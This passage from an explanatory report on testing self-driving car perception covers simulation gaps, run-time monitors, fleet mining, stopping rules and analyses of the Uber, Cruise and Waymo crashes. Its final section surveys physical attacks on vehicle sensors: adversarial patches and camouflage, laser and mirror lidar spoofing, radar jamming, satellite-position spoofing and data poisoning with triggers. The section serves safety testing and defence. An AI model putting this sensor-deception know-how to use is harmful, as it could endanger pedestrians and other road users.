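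Finding difficult scenarios is where most of the research effort goes. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review in which 21 practitioners took part, covers 16 papers on testing end-to-end driving models, and all 16 concentrate on generating critical scenarios. Eight of them search through possible scenarios under set constraints. (Simulated attacks on driving models use similar techniques but look for changes that a person could make on purpose.)

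### The gap between simulated and real sensor data

To find perception failures, a simulator has to produce the camera images and lidar points that the car would receive on a real road. A conventional simulator computes these from three-dimensional models. The detector may find simulated pedestrians too easily if their outlines are cleaner than those of real ones, and it may fail on wet roads that it would handle in reality if the simulated ones look wrong. A simulator's design can determine a result in advance, as with the fog simulator described earlier, which left radar untouched.

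With generated driving worlds, testers don't have to build scenes by hand. A model such as GAIA-1, from the British company Wayve, learns from recorded driving and produces new video in response to text and the car's actions. Sun and colleagues judged in early 2025 that these models look realistic but often get the behaviour of road users and the physics of vehicles wrong, and that the errors become more common as a simulation goes on. They therefore considered the models suited to short scenes, though newer ones may stay accurate for longer.

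The problem is greatest in closed-loop tests, where the car's actions change what it senses next, because each new image builds on earlier generated ones. If a pedestrian disappears, the tester has to check whether the detector missed her or the generator stopped drawing her. A generator trained on recorded driving may also be poor at drawing the rare objects that the car's training data lacked.

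A tester can measure the gap between simulated and real perception failures by recording real drives on a track, rebuilding them in the simulator, and running the same detector on both. The detector should miss the same pedestrians in both versions, not just the same number. Suppose it misses 10 of 100 in each. If they are mostly the same 10, the simulator reproduces the causes of failure. If only one pedestrian is missed in both, the overlap is no better than chance, and the simulator can't be used to predict which real pedestrians the detector will miss. Until someone has made this comparison, a perception failure found in simulation is only a reason to run a track test.

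### Detecting unfamiliar inputs while driving

An out-of-distribution input is a scene or object unlike those the model was trained on. Software in the car can look for such inputs during a trip:

1. Before release, run the model on ordinary driving kept out of training, and record a measure of unfamiliarity. It could be the difference between an image and the nearest training examples, the disagreement among several models, or the error in the car's predictions.
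2. Set an alarm level that ordinary driving rarely exceeds.
3. Compute the same measure continuously on the road.
4. When it passes the alarm level, slow down, stop or ask for help, and save the recording.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) treats this as detecting a change in the car's prediction errors. A classic method, CUSUM, keeps a running total. In a simplified version, the software checks ten times a second how far a cyclist is from the predicted position, subtracts 0.5 metres, and adds the result to a total that can't fall below zero. Normal errors of 0.3 metres keep the total at zero, and soon return it to zero after a single bad prediction. If the errors jump to 1 metre, the total reaches an alarm level of 2 metres after four predictions. At 50 kilometres an hour, the car travels 5.6 metres in that time.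 Doubling the alarm level reduces false alarms but doubles that distance.

This method can't reveal a cyclist the detector never reports, because the car makes no prediction about them and there is no error to measure. Comparing several detectors can help. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) followed a group of models as a car approached a stop sign on a rainy night. Their average confidence rose and then fell, and the models disagreed widely. But models trained on the same data may all miss the same object, so their agreement doesn't show that they detected everything.

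In a related experiment, *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) studied a model that explains its driving in words, and checked whether the explanation matched the planned path. This check looks for inconsistency rather than unfamiliar inputs, but the results show how many false alarms a run-time monitor can produce. Among 100 paths, people judged that the explanation and the path disagreed in 7 of the 9 unsafe cases and in 19 of the 91 safe ones. An automatic monitor did best when it received the path's position relative to the lanes. Without that information, monitors often confused a bend in the road with a sideways manoeuvre.

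With only nine unsafe paths in the sample, the true share that such a check would catch could be anywhere from about 40% to 97%. Unsafe paths are also much rarer on the road than in this sample. If 1 path in 10,000 were unsafe and the same rates applied, only about 1 alarm in 2,700 would be for an unsafe path.

Out-of-distribution detection typically errs by raising an alarm for something new but harmless, such as an unfamiliar advertisement on a bus. It is more dangerous when the detector raises no alarm because a hazardous scene resembles the training data. This can happen when fog hides a stopped car and the image shows only an empty grey road.

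### Mining fleet recordings for disagreement

A fleet records far more driving than people can watch. Software can search it for moments when two sources of information conflict, since at least one of them must then be wrong or incomplete. The basic procedure is:

1. Choose two sources that should agree, and define how much they may differ.
2. Run the comparison over the recordings and save the moments that exceed the limit.
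3. Discard cases with a known innocent explanation.
4. Group similar clips, and have a person review some from each group.
5. Test each suspected weakness on new recordings or on a track.

The software might save every clip in which lidar tracks an object for a second while the camera detector reports nothing there. Faulty timing or alignment can cause the same mismatch. Possenti and colleagues include both in their list of sensor faults, along with firmware that wrongly discards valid detections. If the lidar's clock is a tenth of a second out, a car approaching at a closing speed of 100 kilometres an hour appears almost 3 metres from its position in the camera image. A timing error shifts fast-moving objects most, so reviewers should check whether other objects in the clip are displaced too.

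The software looks for objects that vanish and return between successive images. False alarms usually come from people who really did pass behind a van. Later images can also help find objects the car missed earlier. *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (2026) describes a system that finds events in driving logs from a written description. Before searching, it repairs the recorded tracks by joining fragments and following objects backwards in time. If the car first detected a pedestrian at 15 metres, tracking her backwards may reveal that she was already visible at 40 metres.

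Comparing the car's plan with a human's action can expose errors that all the sensors share. If the driver brakes when the software planned to continue, the driver may have seen something that the car missed. *CoReVLA* (2025) tested a version of this in a driving simulator, where a safety driver in a virtual-reality headset took over in hazardous situations. Each takeover produced a record of the preceding images, the driver's gaze and actions, and the model's behavior. On real roads, drivers also take over because they are impatient or want to change route, and sometimes the driver is wrong.

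Mining can take a lot of searching to find a few useful examples, as it did when Waymo selected clips for its rare-event dataset. Mining also can't find a pedestrian whom the driver and every sensor missed.

### When to stop

One stopping rule comes from ISO 21448 itself. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, explain it using the example of a car that brakes for no reason. The developer sets the highest acceptable rate of the event, A, and the accepted chance, α, of passing a car that is worse than that. The car must then complete a distance of

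−ln(α) / A

without the event happening once. With α at 5%, the top of the fraction is about 3. Taking the human crash rate that Sun and colleagues use, 1.86 per million miles, the car needs about 1.6 million miles without a crash.

If the event occurs, the car fails the test. The developer can't extend the test, because repeated chances would let too many bad cars pass. Depending on how serious the event was, the developer has to change the system and start a new test. Good cars can also fail. A car with half the acceptable event rate has only a 22% chance of passing, and one with a tenth of the acceptable rate has a 74% chance.

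The distance counts only if the test covers the scenarios the car will meet in service, and the formula can't show whether it does. A million miles on dry motorways provide almost no evidence of how the car will handle cyclists on wet city streets. Betschinske and colleagues, whose work was funded by the car-parts supplier Continental, assessed ten ways to shorten road testing, including simulation, and concluded that none can fully replace road testing.

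A search for new kinds of failure needs a different rule for when to stop. Suppose a search has produced 200 failures, and 12 of them are each the only example of their kind. The chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is then roughly 12 in 200, or 6%. Once that chance is small, more runs of the same search are unlikely to find new kinds of failure, and it is better to try a different simulator, wider parameter ranges or fleet recordings. New software or a larger operating domain is a reason to begin the search again.

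The 6% covers only failures that this search can produce, and a search that finds no failures may be unable to find them. An assessor can check this by asking the developer to plant a weakness, such as making the detector ignore cyclists on rainy nights, and then run the search without telling its operators about the weakness. If the simulator gives the planner every cyclist's true position instead of the detector's output, the search will miss the weakness.

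## Working out when a perception error leads to a crash

A detector can make many mistakes on a trip without affecting the drive. It may miss a parked van for a tenth of a second, report a bin as a pedestrian, or lose a cyclist who is riding away down a side street. To pick out the errors that could injure someone, an assessor can ask four questions about each one:

1. Is the object in the car's path, or will it be there when the car arrives?
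2. How long does the error last?
3. Does another sensor or module correct it? Lidar may report what the camera misses, or the emergency brakes may react to any solid object, whatever its class.
4. Is there still room to stop once the car has the right information?

The same questions work for a false detection, except that what matters then is whether the driver behind has room to stop.

### Room to stop

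A car's stopping distance is the distance it covers before the brakes act plus the distance it covers while braking. For a speed v in metres per second, a delay t and a deceleration a, this is

v × t + v² / (2a)

A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared after a half-second delay needs 5.6 + 10.4 = 16 metres to stop from 25 miles an hour. From 65 miles an hour, it needs 14.5 + 70.4, or about 85 metres. The speed is 2.6 times as high, but the stopping distance is more than five times as long because braking distance grows with the square of the speed.

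The last column of this table shows what happens if a child steps out 10 metres ahead.

| Speed (mph) | Stopping distance | Speed when the car reaches the child |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 7 m | Stops in time |
| 20 | 11 m | 8 mph |
| 25 | 16 m | 19 mph |
| 30 | 22 m | 26 mph |
| 45 | 44 m | 45 mph |

Only a car travelling below about 19 miles an hour can stop within the 10 metres. A better detector would help very little, since even a car that reacted with no delay could stop in that distance only if it were travelling below about 24 miles an hour. When a child is hidden until the last moment, the outcome depends mostly on the car's speed before the child appeared.

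When the car has more room than it needs to stop, the formula also shows how long an error can last before it causes a collision. That time is the distance to the object minus the stopping distance, divided by the speed. If a pedestrian stands in the road 40 metres ahead of a car at 25 miles an hour, the car has 24 metres to spare, which is about 2.1 seconds. At 65 miles an hour, with a person 100 metres ahead, it has only half a second. A one-second error would be harmless in the first case but cause a collision in the second.

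### Misses that repeat

Suppose a detector processes ten images a second and misses a pedestrian 30% of the time. If each miss is independent of the last, the chance of missing someone in ten images in a row is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But if the detector misses the same 30% of people every time, the chance is still 30% after ten images, by which time a car going 25 miles an hour has travelled 11 metres.

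Most detectors probably fall between these extremes, because a person's clothing, pose and surroundings change little in a second. Suppose a detector never finds 5% of people and misses each of the others in about 26% of images, independently from one image to the next. Its miss rate per image is again 30%, but after ten images the people it has never detected are almost exactly that 5%. The miss rate per image is therefore not enough to judge the danger. A tester should also report the longest unbroken run of misses for each person and the distance at which steady detection began.

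Scattered misses can also delay the car's reaction. Many trackers accept an object as real only after several detections in a row. If the tracker requires three, and the detector has an independent 70% chance of finding the person in each image, the wait averages about 6.4 images instead of three. At 25 miles an hour, the car travels almost 4 metres further during the longer wait.

### Weighting errors by their effect on the plan

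A planning-aware metric measures how much a perception error changes what the car would do. The tester runs the same planner twice, once with the true list of objects and once with the detector's list, and compares the two plans. An ordinary miss rate gives a missed parked car 80 metres away the same weight as a missed pedestrian in front of the bumper.

One such metric, planning KL divergence, uses a planner that gives a probability to each position the car might take over the next few seconds. If p is the probability of a position with the true list and q its probability with the detector's list, the score is the sum over all positions of

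p × ln(p / q)

The score is zero when the two plans agree. In a simplified example with two options, the planner given the true list assigns a 95% probability to stopping and 5% to driving on. Leaving out a distant parked car changes these to 94% and 6%, which gives a score of about 0.001. Leaving out the pedestrian on the crossing changes them to 10% and 90%, which gives a score of about 2.0, roughly 2,000 times as high.

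The score's reliability depends on the planner. As Xu and colleagues noted, some planners score well without using camera images. Such a planner would produce almost the same plan with or without the pedestrian, so the miss would appear harmless. Any change of plan raises the score, even an unnecessary stop, so a high score doesn't always mean danger. The metric also compares plans at only one moment, so a closed-loop test is needed to show whether the car would recover a second later.

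A simpler measure, for an assessor without access to a planner, is the share of people in the car's path whom the car detects steadily before it is within stopping distance of them. Suppose one detector misses pedestrians in 10% of images, but only those more than 60 metres away, while another misses them in 3% of images, but only those within 16 metres. At 25 miles an hour the first detector is safer, because the car still has room to stop after a miss.

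### Tempe: detected in time, with the wrong predicted path

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any marked crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the car's software recorded.

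| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
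| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The car first detected her from roughly 110 metres away, while travelling at 44 miles an hour. It could have stopped from that speed in about 42 metres, so it had until about two seconds before impact to start responding. At that point, the software was classifying her as a bicycle travelling along the next lane.

The unstable classification was a perception fault, but a rule in the prediction software made it far more dangerous. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the object's tracking history, and with it the evidence that the pedestrian was moving sideways towards the car. It then treated an unknown object as stationary, and usually predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. The software also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing.

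The planner made the outcome worse. When the software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent hard braking for false alarms. Even after that second, the system didn't brake hard, because it was designed to do so only if that would avoid the collision altogether. The car hit her at 39 miles an hour. Braking at the system's maximum of 7 metres per second squared from the start of the emergency would have cut this to about 18 miles an hour. However, the system also limited how quickly braking could build up, so it would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach that maximum.

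Two safeguards that might have corrected the error were not working. Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two companies' radars used the same frequencies. The human operator had been looking down for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators among the contributing factors. This finding is consistent with the technical diagnosis because her job was to catch the software's errors.

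After the crash, Uber revised its software and replayed the sensor data from the crash through it, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*. The new version kept an object's history when its label changed and no longer suppressed braking. Uber reported that the revised software classified the woman correctly at about 88 metres and began controlled braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. Uber ran this simulation itself, and we can't tell from it how much any single change helped, because the new version also contained other changes.

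### Cruise: a late reaction, then a wrong one

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise (2024) published an analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found no hardware failure or software malfunction that could have contributed.

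The Cruise car had tracked the woman correctly for more than half a minute before the Nissan hit her, and had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision. The fault was in prediction and planning, because the planner checked only whether either of them would enter the Cruise car's path, not whether they would hit each other.

After the Nissan's impact, the car classified and tracked her only intermittently. When she landed in its lane, the car was 6.55 metres from the point of contact and travelling at 18.4 miles an hour. Exponent calculated that braking at that instant would have avoided her, but with a half-second delay the car would have needed almost 10 metres to stop. The car sent a braking command only a quarter of a second before contact. The software braked because it had registered occupied space ahead, even though it no longer had a steady track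 of her. This backup partly corrected the perception error, but too late to reduce the impact speed much.

The better opportunity came 2.9 seconds before contact, when the Nissan struck her. The Cruise car was then about 23 metres from where it would hit her, travelling slowly enough to stop in about 9 metres. Exponent concludes that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the car had reacted to the Nissan's impact. Given the recorded times and speeds, this is hard to accept for a car that reacts within half a second, although the public version of the analysis omits confidential parts. Exponent's claim that a human driver would probably have hit her is more plausible, because Exponent assumes that people take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

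In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) also argues that the car could have avoided her, and criticises how it drove earlier. While she crossed its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because it predicted she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. The prediction was correct, but the car left little margin in case she turned back.

The dragging had different causes. At the moment of contact, the car's body hid most of the woman from the relevant lidars, and the software wrongly placed her at the side of the car. The car therefore tried to pull over instead of making the emergency stop that a frontal impact would have triggered. It was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept it from treating that lane as a place to stop. It moved off about a twentieth of a second after stopping, and halted again only after its software detected a mismatch in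 its wheel speeds.

Perception and the map were both wrong here, but the policy of moving after a collision made those errors much more harmful. Koopman thinks the car should have had to get approval from remote staff before it moved. The staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already pulling over by then. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and said the updated version would have kept the car stationary.

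### Santa Monica: a child hidden until the last moment

A Waymo car hit a 9-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives preliminary findings based on video from the school and the car. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queuing at a stop sign and ran across the road between her vehicle and the large SUV in front of it. The Waymo car was driving in the other direction at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph zone. The girl reported minor injuries.

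Waymo told Fox News in a statement that its system detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked to under 6 miles an hour before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 miles an hour. The Robot Report points out that this comparison is hard to verify because Waymo hasn't released a video.

If Waymo's account is right, the detector worked but the car had too little room to stop. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 metres per second squared, a car takes about 8 metres to slow from 17 to 6 miles an hour. From 15 miles an hour, it would have stopped in about 7 metres. Driving 2 miles an hour slower might therefore have prevented the collision, though this rough estimate depends on the assumed delay and braking.

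Waymo's comparison puts a human driver in the same situation as the car, so it tests how fast each would react but doesn't settle whether the car should have been going slower. A careful driver might already have slowed down beside a queue of cars dropping children at school. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) opens an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution given the time, the school and the children nearby. That is mainly a question about driving policy. Detectors in published tests miss children more often than adults, but there is no public evidence that the car's detector missed a child here.

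### The flooded road: detected and driven into

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo recalled the driving software on all 3,791 affected vehicles because the software might slow for such water on faster roads without stopping.

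Since the car detected the hazard and responded to it, the fault seems to lie in planning or policy. But Waymo left the field for the cause of the defect blank, and perception may have contributed. A car can detect water without being able to measure its depth, so the planner has to choose a response without knowing whether the water is dangerous. Stopping in a fast lane also risks a rear-end collision, which may explain why the problem was limited to faster roads.

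On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. This didn't change how the cars respond to water, so a car that met unexpected water on a fast road could still make the same mistake. Waymo was still developing a final remedy when it filed the report in May.

### Telling the faults apart

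An investigator should start with the last moment the car could have stopped and check what the software had recorded by then. In this table, a planning fault means the software chose a poor path or speed. A policy fault means the software followed its design, but the design accepted too much risk.

| Fault | Signs in the records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The object is missing, in the wrong place, or keeps changing class | The Cruise car placed the woman at its side when she was in front |
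| Prediction | The object's position is right but its expected path is wrong | Uber's software expected the woman to stay still or move along the next lane |
| Planning | The object and its path are right, but the car's plan still conflicts with them | The Waymo car detected the flood and drove on, if its rules required it to stop |
| Policy | Each module works as designed, but the car has too little margin | Uber's software held back the brakes for a second |

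Several faults can contribute to one crash, so the investigator should replay the recording and correct one stage at a time. If the car stops in time once the planner has the object's true position and class, the perception error contributed to the crash. If it still doesn't stop, the investigator corrects the predicted path as well. The corrections should include only what the sensors could have recorded. Giving the planner the Santa Monica child's position while she was still behind the SUV would prevent the collision in a replay, but would lead the investigator to wrongly blame the detector.

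An end-to-end driving model may have no list of objects to correct. The investigator can instead edit the pedestrian out of the recording and run the model again. If the planned path is the same with and without her, the model wasn't responding to her. This doesn't show whether the model failed to detect her or predicted that she would move away.

The fault can also lie outside the car's software. In Austin, Texas, a remote agent gave a Waymo car wrong information about a school bus, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026).

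Without the car's records, an outsider can judge what it detected only from its movements. If a car slows as it approaches a hazard and has no other reason to, it has probably detected something. But a car that doesn't slow may still have detected the hazard. When the Cruise car sped up towards the woman in its lane, a bystander could have concluded that it hadn't detected her, but it was tracking her the whole time.

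## How other people can manipulate what the car perceives

People can deceive a self-driving car without breaking into its computer by changing the light, radio waves and printed words that reach it from the street. A hiding attack makes a real object go undetected, and an appearing attack makes the car report an object that isn't there. Other attacks change the label the car gives an object, shift the object's bounding box so that the tracker follows the wrong spot, or flood the software with false objects so that it reacts late.

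Attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to know. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or designs the attack on a different model and hopes it works on the target too. A grey-box attack falls in between. Anyone can get white-box knowledge of a published model such as NVIDIA's Alpamayo, but an outsider would have to attack Waymo's or Tesla's models as black boxes.

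The survey by Khan and colleagues gives the broadest picture of the research. From 124 papers, they selected 48 peer-reviewed studies published from 2019 to 2025 and sorted them into 20 methods of attack. Of these studies, 17 target cameras, 17 lidar, 7 radar and 7 fused sensors. Black-box attacks are mostly limited to cameras, while most lidar and radar attacks assume white-box knowledge. Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests. These counts reflect what researchers found practical to study, which may differ from what is most dangerous on the road.

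### Why training on many images leaves openings

A detector's score for an object depends on thousands of pixel values. Suppose a patch of the image is 100 pixels wide and 100 high, with three colour values per pixel, or 30,000 values. In a simplified detector, raising any one value by a single brightness level moves the score up or down by 0.001. Changing every value by two levels in random directions typically moves the score by about 0.35 (0.002 × √30,000), because the effects mostly cancel. Someone who chooses the direction of each change so that all the effects add up can move the score by 60 (0.002 × 30,000).

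Real networks are more complicated, but for small changes they behave roughly like this. Ordinary variation in light, dirt and wear resembles the random changes, so training on millions of street images teaches the model to tolerate it. Those images almost never contain a pattern in which thousands of small effects all shift the score in the same direction. An attacker can find one by repeatedly adjusting a pattern in whichever direction lowers the score.

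Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, compared such a pattern with plain patches by pasting them onto objects in everyday photographs and testing three detectors. Average precision was 54 out of 100 with a grey patch, 56 with random noise and 28 with the designed pattern. Covering part of the object therefore can't explain most of the drop.

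The researchers designed the pattern using two of the three detectors. The score on the third still fell from 57 with the grey patch to 32 with the pattern. Detectors trained for the same task seem to share some weaknesses, so an attacker may not need the model in the car. The study also describes successful tests with printed patches but gives no success rates.

An ordinary blind spot causes misses at some rate in normal driving, so a tester can measure it by collecting enough examples. A pattern designed to fool the detector almost never occurs by chance, so how often it appears on the road depends on whether someone puts it there. A detector could pass a test on a million ordinary stop signs and still fail on the first one that carries the pattern. A search for the most likely failures won't help much either, because it penalizes improbable disturbances.

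Attackers could also create a weakness during training through data poisoning, in which they plant examples that teach the model to make a mistake whenever it detects a chosen trigger. Khan and colleagues cite a study that used traffic cones to trigger errors in lane detection. The attacker needs access to the training data, but afterwards an ordinary object is enough to cause the error.

### Patterns on signs, roads and vehicles

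The best-known example dates from 2018, when researchers used stickers to make a neural network misread a stop sign. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, lists it as a white-box attack on a classifier. A classifier labels an image that already shows a sign, whereas a car must first find the sign and then recognise it in many images as it approaches. The stickers are now mainly of historical interest. By 2021 other researchers had used projected images to attack full detectors and patterns on the road surface to attack lane-keeping software.

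A printed pattern has to work from many distances and angles, so the attacker looks for the pattern p that minimises the average of s(p, t), where s is the detector's score for the object and t is a random combination of distance, angle and light. Such a pattern is harder to find than one that fools the detector in a single photograph, and it still tends to fail at steep angles or when printing changes its colours.

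Covering a whole vehicle with camouflage helps an attack work from more angles. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a camouflage designed to hide a car from systems that merge several camera views into one map seen from above. Earlier patterns aimed to lower one model's final detection score, but this one disturbs the part of the merged map where the car should appear. Many different models build such a map.

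The researchers designed the pattern in a simulator with white-box access to one model, then applied it to a full-size Audi and photographed the car from various distances and directions. The pattern succeeded 51% of the time on average against models they had no access to, where success meant that the model detected the car in normal paint but not in the camouflage. In simulation, an older attack that used small patches did little better than normal paint.

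The 51% figure warrants some caution. All the black-box detection models in the study were variants of the model used to design the pattern, so an unrelated system might be harder to fool. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the car's true position closely enough, so some "hidden" cars may have been detected but in the wrong place. The test used sets of 150 images rather than a drive, so it doesn't show whether the car would stay hidden long enough to cause a crash. The models also used only cameras, and paint doesn't hide a car's shape from lidar.

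### Light aimed at cameras

A projector can put an image of a sign on a wall, or change how a real sign looks, without leaving anything behind. A laser shone into the camera can add false colours or wash out part of the picture. The attacker needs a clear line of sight to the sign or the camera but may not need to know much about the model. Khan and colleagues describe black-box attacks of this kind, as well as attacks that use sound to disturb the camera and blur its image.

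Daylight is the main obstacle to projection. Direct sun gives about 100,000 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface), while a street lamp gives roughly 10. A projector that adds 200 lux to a sign makes it about 20 times brighter under the street lamp at night but only 0.2% brighter in full sun.

Infrared light would be invisible to people nearby, but car cameras have filters that block most of it. According to Khan and colleagues, an attacker would need a far stronger beam to get through, and haze, dust and sunlight weaken the effect over distance. A beam that is too strong saturates the pixels, which may lower the detector's confidence in the false object. Khan and colleagues compare the studies by method, setting and attacker knowledge rather than by success rate, so their survey doesn't show how reliable projection is.

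### False and suppressed lidar returns

If a lidar unit fires and someone else's laser pulse reaches it 67 billionths of a second later, the unit records a surface 10 metres away. An appearing attack uses many such pulses to create a false object. The attacker has to know when and where the lidar will fire next, because a timing error of 7 billionths of a second moves a point by about a metre. Many newer units vary their timing at random, which defeats this method.

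A hiding attack needs less precision. The attacker sends so many strong pulses that they overwrite the real reflections, and the object's points disappear. Some newer units use pulse fingerprinting: they send pulses in pairs with a varying gap and reject any returning pulses whose gap doesn't match. This makes hiding harder, but some of the attacker's pulses can still match by chance.

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, tested both kinds of attack on a car driving at up to 60 kilometres an hour. Earlier attacks on moving vehicles had reached at most 5 kilometres an hour. The car carried a lidar and drove towards a pedestrian standing beside the lane, while a roadside device aimed at the lidar from as far as 110 metres away. The road was private, straight and flat, and the researchers knew the sensor's height.

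At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack hid the pedestrian at least 96% of the time until the car was 20 metres away. Without the attack, the detector found the pedestrian every time at 20 to 30 metres. With a half-second delay and firm braking, a car at this speed needs about 31 metres to stop, so a car relying on this lidar alone would detect the pedestrian too late to stop in time.

The results for a lidar with pulse fingerprinting are weaker. The researchers designed a second attack for it, using partial knowledge of the unit's scan timing. At 60 kilometres an hour, the attack succeeded every time beyond 40 metres but only 50% of the time at 20 to 30 metres. Even without an attack, the detector used in this test found the pedestrian only 49% of the time at that range, so the attack may have added little or nothing there.

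The researchers also attacked a small vehicle running the open-source Autoware software at night. Driving at 5 kilometres an hour, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable car without the attack but hit it during the attack. At 15 kilometres an hour, it stopped for a false wall and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. The vehicle's lidar was an older type with a predictable firing pattern, and its detector used only lidar.

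According to another survey, *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a hiding attack can cause a collision only if the attacker keeps the object hidden until the car is close to it and the car's sensor fusion relies mostly on lidar. If the car has several lidars, the attack would presumably also have to reach every one that covers the object.

An attacker can create false lidar readings with a mirror and no electronics. Suppose a mirror 15 metres ahead deflects the laser pulse to a wall 10 metres to the side. The reflection returns by the same route, but the lidar calculates distance as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so it records a surface 25 metres ahead. A mirror in front of a real object can hide it by sending the pulses elsewhere. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) confirmed both effects in controlled experiments and showed that they could trigger hazardous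 driving in Autoware. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model but has to place the mirror at the right angle.

Electromagnetic interference can also alter a lidar's output. PhantomLiDAR, a Zhejiang University study summarised in Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025* (2025), used it instead of laser light.

Lidar spoofing can also make a car misjudge its own position, because false points can shift where its surroundings seem to match its map. In tests on ground vehicles, *SLAMSpoof* (2025) attacked three popular positioning methods and caused errors of more than 4.2 metres in each, which is wider than a typical lane. Such attacks often fail in cities, where buildings and poles provide many correct points. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) improved the success rate in cities by moving the false points over time to mislead the matching. The car's motion sensors could still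 reveal the attack because laser light doesn't affect them.

### False radar echoes and satellite positions

A fairly weak transmitter nearby can drown out a real radar echo. The radar's own signal spreads out on the way to an object and again on the way back, so doubling the distance cuts the echo to a sixteenth of its strength. An attacker's signal travels only one way, so doubling the distance cuts it only to a quarter.

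*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey of attacks on radio-based sensing, distinguishes jamming from spoofing. Jamming fills the receiver with noise so that it fails to detect objects. Spoofing imitates the radar's signal with small changes that produce false readings. Delaying the signal by an extra 100 billionths of a second makes an object seem 15 metres farther away, and slightly changing the frequency gives it a false speed. The survey also describes an attack that falsifies distance and speed together, and another study that sets out five driving scenarios, including emergency braking and false readings for cruise control.

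The attacker has to match the radar's signal closely, and most of the radar studies in Khan and colleagues' survey assume the attacker knows the system in detail. Specially shaped or metal-covered objects can also change what radar detects without transmitting anything. Researchers have studied radar less than cameras or lidar, even though a car depends on it most in fog, when its other sensors are weakest.

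A satellite receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of signals sent from about 20,000 kilometres away. These signals are very faint when they reach the ground, so a nearby transmitter can replace them with stronger false ones. A timing error of 10 billionths of a second in one signal changes the measured distance to that satellite by 3 metres.

Most self-driving cars combine satellite position with other sources and give more weight to sources with smaller expected errors. In a simple version, each source's weight is 1/σ², where σ is its expected error in metres. If the lidar match has an expected error of 0.1 metres and the satellite position has one of 1 metre, their weights are 100 and 1. A false satellite position 5 metres to the side then moves the combined estimate by only about 5 centimetres. On an open road with few landmarks, the lidar match might have an expected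 error of 2 metres and a weight of 0.25, and the same false position would move the estimate by 4 metres.

Two of the seven fused-sensor studies in Khan and colleagues' survey target satellite positioning. Wong and colleagues attacked research systems, two of which have a backup rule that steers by the next GPS target. The rule guards against model errors, but an outsider could undermine it by falsifying the GPS signal.

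### Deceiving several sensors at once

Sensor fusion should make deception harder, because a printed pattern has no effect on lidar and a false laser pulse usually has no effect on a camera. How much harder depends on what the software does when the sensors disagree. By fooling a single sensor, an attacker can make a false object appear if the software accepts anything one sensor reports, or hide a real object if it requires the sensors to agree.

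An attacker can also make false lidar data appear to agree with the camera. A single camera image doesn't record distance, so false lidar points at 15 metres may seem to match a real car 40 metres ahead in the same direction. Khan and colleagues call this a frustum attack, after the cone-like region of space that a box in an image could represent. The camera data are genuine, so a check for disagreement between the sensors may not catch the attack.

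A specially made object can deceive several sensors at once. Its shape changes the lidar points, its surface pattern changes the camera image, and its material and angles change the radar echo. The attacker can leave it in the road without aiming or timing anything, but has to find a design that works on every sensor. Khan and colleagues cite an experiment in which such objects interfered with cameras, lidar and radar together. Of the seven studies on fused sensors, they identify only four with coordinated attacks on more than one sensor. The attacks in the other three disturb one sensor and rely on the fusion software to pass on the error.

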